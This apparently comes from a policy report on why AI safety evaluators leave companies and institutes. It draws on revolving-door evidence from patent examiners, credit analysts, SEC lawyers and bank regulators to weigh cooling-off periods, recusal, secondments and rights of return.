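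A comparison with DeepMind suggests that general turnover doesn't fully explain the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company. That is 45%, almost the same as Kokotajlo's figure for OpenAI's AGI safety group. But the AlphaFold2 researchers left over the five years since the paper appeared, at a rate of about 11% a year, while the safety researchers left within months.

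Money explains many departures from AI companies. Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that rivals attracted people with large cash offers and with shares that could rise sharply in value when the companies go public. Money explains the public resignations less well. Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up shares or expected to, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. However, a researcher whose shares have already made her rich can afford to resign on principle. Mills points out that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years, and had presumably received their shares by then.

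Money can also hide dissatisfaction. Anthropic has the best retention in SignalFire's table, although its chief executive refused to match the pay packages Meta was offering. Its staff may have stayed because they believe in the company, or because they expected their shares to gain more in value than Meta would pay them. If they stayed for the shares, some will leave once they can easily sell them.

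Few people who publicly explain why they left an AI company mention exhaustion. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines, was an exception. She said in 2026 that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. The two accounts are compatible, since research may be less tiring than running a company, but they show that we can learn little about a departure from a single stated reason.

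In public statements, departing staff most often say they left because they had lost confidence in their employer. Leike, Kokotajlo, Hitzig and Robinson all give this reason in some form, and several people gave up money or influence by leaving. But people who leave for more pay don't usually explain it publicly, so these statements may overstate how common the reason is. Loss of confidence also isn't limited to safety staff, since Coxon and Cunningham had lost it too.

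### Why few leavers mention promotion

None of the eight leavers gave slow promotion as their main reason for going, though Brundage's case comes closest. When he joined OpenAI, his work ranged from safety testing methods to national and international policy. The company later hired more senior people from government and business, who took over parts of his work. People in Silicon Valley call it "getting layered" when a company puts new senior staff above an early employee. By October 2024, Brundage was working only on preparations for AGI, and his economics team was about to move to the new chief economist. Meyer suggests that losing the team may have finally prompted him to leave, but this is only a guess, since Brundage didn't mention being layered in his farewell post.

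Career structures can also drive people out without changing their job grade. Without computing power, researchers have no results to show a promotion committee, and if they can't publish, they have little to show another employer. Both complaints recur among people who leave, but neither is limited to safety staff. OpenAI also refused or cut funding for researchers outside its main language-model work, according to TechBriefly. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think this may have weakened its appeal to scientists in general.

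The lack of public statements about promotion is weak evidence that promotion doesn't matter. Suppose 30 safety staff leave, 10 because they saw no future in the company and 20 because they had lost confidence in its leaders. If 5% of the first group and half of the second explain their reasons publicly, readers will see about ten statements about lost confidence and probably none about careers, even though poor career prospects caused a third of the departures.

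The people who attract news coverage are also unusually senior. Leike, Brundage, Sharma and Robinson all led a team or an area of work, a level most evaluators never reach. A mid-level tester who has twice been passed over for promotion is unlikely to interest a reporter. She may also keep quiet because complaining about her career would look petty beside a warning about human extinction.

SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention partly to clear paths for advancement that don't require moving into management, but it doesn't test this against other explanations, such as the rising value of Anthropic's shares. Its 2026 report finds that the best-paid specialists at large technology firms now earn at least as much as directors. That should make it easier to keep engineers who don't want to manage, though the report doesn't show how many of these specialists are evaluators.

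If the evaluators who left a company had gone much longer without a promotion than those of the same grade who stayed, slow promotion was probably one cause of their departure, even if they gave other reasons in their farewell messages.

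## Moving between evaluators and the organisations they evaluate

An evaluator who resigns from an AI company may soon be testing models again at a rival, a government institute or a non-profit, so her resignation may not be a loss to the field of AI evaluation. Suppose every organisation in the field loses 20% of its evaluators a year, and three-quarters of those who leave take evaluation jobs elsewhere in it. The field would then lose only 5% of its evaluators a year, and the average evaluator would spend five years with each employer and 20 years in evaluation.

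An evaluator who moves to another evaluation job stays in the field, but confidentiality agreements stop them from using much of what they learned about one company's models at the next. The field loses an evaluator when one transfers to a product team, even within the same company.

### Documented moves

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had all worked for other organisations in the field. Korbak and colleagues describe in their letter how they came to the company. Shortly before the dismissals, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Josh Engels also left Google around then for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

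| Researcher | Earlier employer | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Jasmine Wang | AISI, where she led a team | OpenAI, where she had been an intern in 2019 |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research, an independent evaluator he helped to start in 2023 | OpenAI |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR |
| Josh Engels | Google | Independent research |

All five stayed in safety work, so the field lost nobody, but the moves changed who could evaluate whom. AISI and Apollo each lost an experienced person to a company, while METR gained one from a company. Five people who became known through a dismissal or a resignation are too small and selective a sample to show whether moves to companies or to evaluators are more common.

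There seems to be no published dataset of such moves, and SignalFire's and Zeki's figures don't single out safety staff. Research on bank regulators suggests that one could be built. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators to trace moves in and out of the agencies over 25 years. A similar study of AI could start from the names on published evaluations and record where each person works every year, but it would miss anyone who does only confidential testing.

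Moves can hurt the public even when nobody leaves the profession. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) studies stock analysts who stop publishing research and join investment institutions. They tend to be the more accurate analysts, and their new employers use what they know. After they leave, share prices reflect the available information less well, especially for companies that are complex or that few other analysts cover. AI models are also complex, and few outsiders examine them before release. A skilled evaluator who moves from a government institute to a company may do just as much for safety there, but the government will have one fewer person who can tell whether the company's own tests are any good.

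### Reputation and confidential work

An evaluator's chances of moving depend on what other employers know about her. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analysed how this affects people's work. In his model of "career concerns", an employee receives her wage in advance and no bonus, so she has no immediate reason to work hard. But employers don't know how able she is, and they will base her future wages on what she produces now. Her output in each period is

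*y* = *η* + *a* + *ε*,

where *η* is her ability, *a* is her effort and *ε* is luck. Employers see only the total. They begin with an estimate of her ability and revise it when her output differs from what they expected. The share of the difference that they attribute to ability is

*w* = *σ*²(ability) / (*σ*²(ability) + *σ*²(luck)),

where each *σ*² is a variance, which measures how uncertain employers are about her ability or how much luck varies. An unusually good result raises their estimate a lot if luck plays a small part, and only a little if luck plays a large one.

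Confidentiality has the same effect as luck, because it makes results harder for outsiders to judge. With the spread in ability set to 1, outside employers might judge an evaluator's published work with an error of 0.5, which makes *w* 0.8. If they have only a vague line in her CV and a cautious reference, the error might be 2 and *w* only 0.2. Equally good work would then raise her next salary four times as much if she published it.

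The effect is strongest early in a career. By the time employers are judging her sixth published result, *w* has fallen from 0.8 to 0.16, because they already know roughly how good she is. Holmstrom concludes that young people tend to work harder than is efficient and that the incentive fades later. Employers aren't fooled by the extra effort, since they expect it from everyone, but someone who doesn't make it will look less able than she is. The incentive lasts longer if ability keeps changing, because old results stop being informative. This may well be true of AI evaluation, where methods go out of date quickly. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics without changing the nature of the results.

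Secrecy can help an employer keep its evaluators, since rivals will offer less to someone whose work they can't see. But candidates who understand this may ask for higher starting pay or choose a job where they can publish.

When an AISI evaluator tests a company's model, the company's engineers soon learn whether she was right about its weaknesses. Her work is confidential, so the company is better placed than most other employers to recognise her talent and offer her a job.

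### Two predictions about the revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of staff between evaluators or regulators and the organisations they oversee. Economists have two opposing theories of how the prospect of such a move affects people's work. An evaluator who hopes to join a company may go easy on it to avoid making enemies there. Or she may be especially rigorous, because the company wants to hire people who are good at finding faults. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls these the "rent-seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses.

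Lucca and colleagues also discuss the possibility of "regulatory schooling", in which regulators favour complicated rules because private employers will pay more for someone who understands them. An AI evaluator could similarly benefit from a testing procedure so complicated that every company needs to hire someone who has run it.

### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. After two years, examiners earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on up to $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

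Patent examiners granted applications from their future employers at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than applications from other firms. The average grant rate was 63%. The smaller figure comes from comparing each examiner's decisions about different firms and adjusting for differences between the firms, so a generally lenient examiner or a firm with good applications can't explain it. Examiners also couldn't easily pick out strong applications from a favourite firm, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical units.

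Tabakovic and Wollmann report several findings that weigh against the possibility that examiners simply admired certain firms, and for that reason both approved their patents and applied for jobs there. Examiners who later left were also about 5 points more generous to firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which they might have joined but didn't. Their extra generosity to future employers averaged 7.4 points in years when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 points in years of strong growth. They were also more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to look for work, while colleagues who stayed in government showed no such preference.

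Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. Yet the other patents these examiners granted received 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left seem to have been good at the job except when dealing with firms they might join.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that all of this can happen without a corrupt bargain. An examiner may simply avoid annoying someone he will soon ask for a job. He has plenty of freedom to do so, since supervisors are supposed to review junior examiners' decisions but mostly approve them without much scrutiny.

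### Credit analysts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave to work for those companies. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated these ratings before changing jobs, but there was no sign that they inflated their ratings of other companies. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

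Stock analysts behave similarly. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that analysts biased their earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations in the year before joining a company they covered.

The best evidence for the opposite prediction also comes from credit ratings. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings they gave to securities built from bundles of loans. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating, so the analysts couldn't improve their own scores. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to join one of these banks.

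Banks may simply have hired the most talented analysts. To test whether the prospect of a job also made analysts work harder, Kempf measured how each analyst's accuracy changed when banks were hiring more, or when colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products left for banks. A one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38–44%. This effect is large, but the estimate assumes that a hiring boom changed analysts' accuracy only through their job prospects.

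Kempf also found favouritism. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to join that bank, while analysts who were generally optimistic were no more likely to get a job at a bank.

### Lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They examined 284 civil cases about misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007, and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers who worked on them. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms, 11% left for other employers and 58% stayed.

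The lawyers who joined private firms won larger damages than their colleagues, but did not otherwise get tougher results. The difference was clearer among lawyers who went to firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work, rather than a typical firm, was associated with 28% higher damages and with increases of 6.8% in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and 7.4% in the likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive. These firms apparently wanted to hire lawyers who had won cases against them. But some results were weaker among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, where connections may have mattered more.

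The study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring and has no data on those it dropped. A lawyer could do a future employer's client a much bigger favour by never filing a case. deHaan and colleagues also can't fully separate lawyers who worked harder from lawyers who were better to begin with.

Lucca and colleagues looked at whole agencies instead of individual decisions. They found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and that more people joined the agencies at those times too. If regulators earned their next job by being lenient, one would expect fewer to leave when enforcement was strict. The pattern therefore fits regulatory schooling better than regulators trading leniency for jobs. But the researchers acknowledge that the totals could hide individual regulators who were lenient with a particular bank.

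Their data are more directly useful on retention. Of people who started work at a bank regulator in 1988, 88% stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. If each group lost the same share of its remaining members every year, annual losses rose from about 4% to 14%. Some of the increase may not be real, because people tend to leave short jobs from decades ago off their CVs, which makes the earlier group seem to have stayed longer than it did. Better-educated regulators also left sooner, and regulators of all kinds were more likely to leave when the economy was doing well.

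### Why the results differ

Most of the evidence for rigour concerns how people do their job in general, while the evidence for leniency concerns how they treat a particular future employer, so both can be true of the same person. Suppose a typical evaluator finds 80% of the flaws in each model she tests. A more ambitious colleague tests models from five companies and finds 85% of the flaws in four of them, but only 70% in the model from the company she hopes to join. Her average is 82%, so researchers who measured only overall performance would conclude that the revolving door makes evaluators better, even though users of the fifth company's model would be less well protected.

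Who sees the work also matters. SEC lawsuits are public, so a lawyer who wins large damages impresses law firms across the field. A patent examiner who rejects a weak application impresses hardly anyone and irritates the firm that filed it. By Holmstrom's reasoning, rigour helps a career more when the work is visible. If so, evaluators whose reports are public have more reason to be tough than those who report only to the company and a few officials.

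Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI evaluators, whose situation has features of both kinds of case. Companies want testers who find flaws, so that they can fix them before an attacker or a customer finds them. A tester who misses an obvious flaw shows the company that she isn't worth hiring. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so almost every company she tests is also a possible employer. Patent examiners were also lenient with firms that might have hired them, and an AI evaluator who did the same would be lenient with most of the industry.

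An institute could check for this bias cheaply by having a second evaluator repeat a sample of tests. There would be reason to worry if evaluators who later joined a company had missed unusually many of the flaws that the second evaluator found in that company's models, but not in other companies' models. With only a handful of such moves a year, the institute would need several years of results to tell bias from chance.

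People who move from a company to an evaluator could also be biased towards old colleagues or against an employer they left in anger. Benton wrote that competition pushes all leading companies to invest too little in safety, so Anthropic might fear that he would judge its models harshly. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't, though they had data on only 195 lawyer-case pairs.

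### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or "cooling-off" period, temporarily bars people who leave a public body from certain jobs or contacts. It is meant to stop them from being lenient before they leave and from using their connections afterwards, though it probably does more to limit the use of connections. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate posts. They found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left the agency within the previous two years. This suggests that a ban of a few months would end while the connections were still valuable.

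A narrow ban is easy to get round. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not personally appear before the agency for the firm's clients for a year. POGO pointed out that he could still advise colleagues who did appear.

A ban on taking the job at all is stricter, but it can deter people from joining the public body. Suppose a researcher expects to spend three years at an institute and then join a company that will pay her £200,000 a year. If she has to wait a year and can earn £80,000 at a university, the ban costs her £120,000 before tax. Spread over her three years at the institute, that is like a pay cut of £40,000 a year. Her knowledge will also be a year out of date when she starts at the company, which matters more in AI than in patent law.

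The same ban gives an evaluator who has already joined a reason to stay, because it makes leaving expensive. An institute that introduced one might therefore lose fewer staff but attract fewer and weaker applicants. It should track both attrition and applications before deciding that the ban works. Existing staff might also rush to leave before the new rule applied to them.

The institute could pay people during the wait. If 15 evaluators earning an average of £105,000 left for companies each year, this would cost about £1.6 million a year for people who were no longer doing evaluations. Spending the money on higher pay for those who stay might do more good.

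Kempf recommends weighing how much a ban would reduce favouritism against how much it would reduce effort, and suggests that barring analysts only from organisations they have recently rated would do less harm than barring them from the whole industry. This is good advice for a rating agency, whose analysts may have dozens of potential employers, but it would help AI evaluators much less. An evaluator who had tested models from all the leading companies in her last year in the job couldn't join any of them, so the targeted ban would be almost as severe as the broad one. An institute could soften it by assigning each evaluator to only one or two companies, but this would reduce flexibility and make her more likely to become attached to them.

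### Rules in Britain, the United States and the EU

In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules apply to all civil servants, including AISI's evaluators. For staff below the senior grades, the rules normally last a year after they leave and require permission for a new job only in certain circumstances, for example if they had official dealings with the new employer or saw its competitors' commercial secrets. An evaluator who had tested several companies' models would probably meet both conditions. Her old department can approve the job, attach conditions such as a ban on lobbying, or make her wait, but it has little power to enforce its decision.

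American federal law mostly restricts what former officials do in a new job, not which job they take. A former federal employee may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which she was substantially involved. Senior officials also face a limited ban on contacting their old agency, usually for a year, but an ordinary evaluator's basic pay is too low for this ban to apply. An evaluator at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could therefore generally join a company soon after testing its model, as long as she didn't then deal with the government about the same matter and kept secret what she had learned about the company's rivals.

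Congress has been stricter with bank examiners. A senior examiner who had continuing responsibility for a bank for at least two months of her last year in the job can't work for that bank for a year after leaving. Kempf suggests this kind of targeted ban, but the rule doesn't cover AI evaluators.

The EU has the broadest rule of the three. Former staff must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or set conditions if the job is related to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the institution's interests. The rule also covers contract agents who handled sensitive information, which should include most of the AI Office's technology specialists. It is especially hard on these specialists because their contracts are limited to six years, so even those who want to stay may have to look for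 another job.

None of these rules covers evaluators at METR or Apollo, which are private organisations, or testers employed by the companies. What they can do next depends on their contracts and their employers' policies. California, where several leading AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so companies there have to keep their evaluators by other means.

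### Recusal, secondments and the right to return

Recusal means withdrawing from work in which one has a personal interest. American officials generally have to do this as soon as they start negotiating for a job with an organisation that their work affects. Because evaluators can still take the job, the rule burdens them little and is unlikely to deter people from applying for evaluation work. But an evaluator could become lenient long before any negotiation, when the rule does not yet apply. Patent examiners, for example, favoured firms that never hired them. Recusal also reduces a small team's capacity. If only two people at an institute can test for biological dangers and one is negotiating for a job with a company, the other has to test that company's model alone.

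Someone on secondment works temporarily for another organisation but stays on the original employer's staff. In September 2026, OpenAI promised access to independent evaluators. Korbak and colleagues describe this as a commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company with access like an employee's, which would resemble a secondment. An embedded evaluator from METR could see problems early without depending on OpenAI for her salary or promotion. But OpenAI's managers would also see her work every day, and so would know better than any other employer how good she is. OpenAI might then hire her, after METR had paid her salary while its managers got to know her work.

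Secondments from a company to a government institute create a more serious conflict, because the evaluator already knows her future employer. If she tests her own company's model, she has the same reason to be lenient as the patent examiners. If she tests a rival's model, she will return to her company knowing the rival's secrets. Secondments from universities avoid most of these problems, although academics may have fewer of the practical skills the institute needs.

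An institute could also let its own evaluators leave for a company and return within, say, two years. This would make a job at the institute less risky to accept, since people could try a company later without giving up public service for good. If 15 of 100 evaluators left each year and five eventually came back, the permanent loss would fall from 15% to 10%, and the five would return knowing how a company tests its models. They would have to sell any shares they had received and avoid working on their former employer's models for a while. At AISI, the right to return would need to cover the technical allowance as well as the civil service grade.
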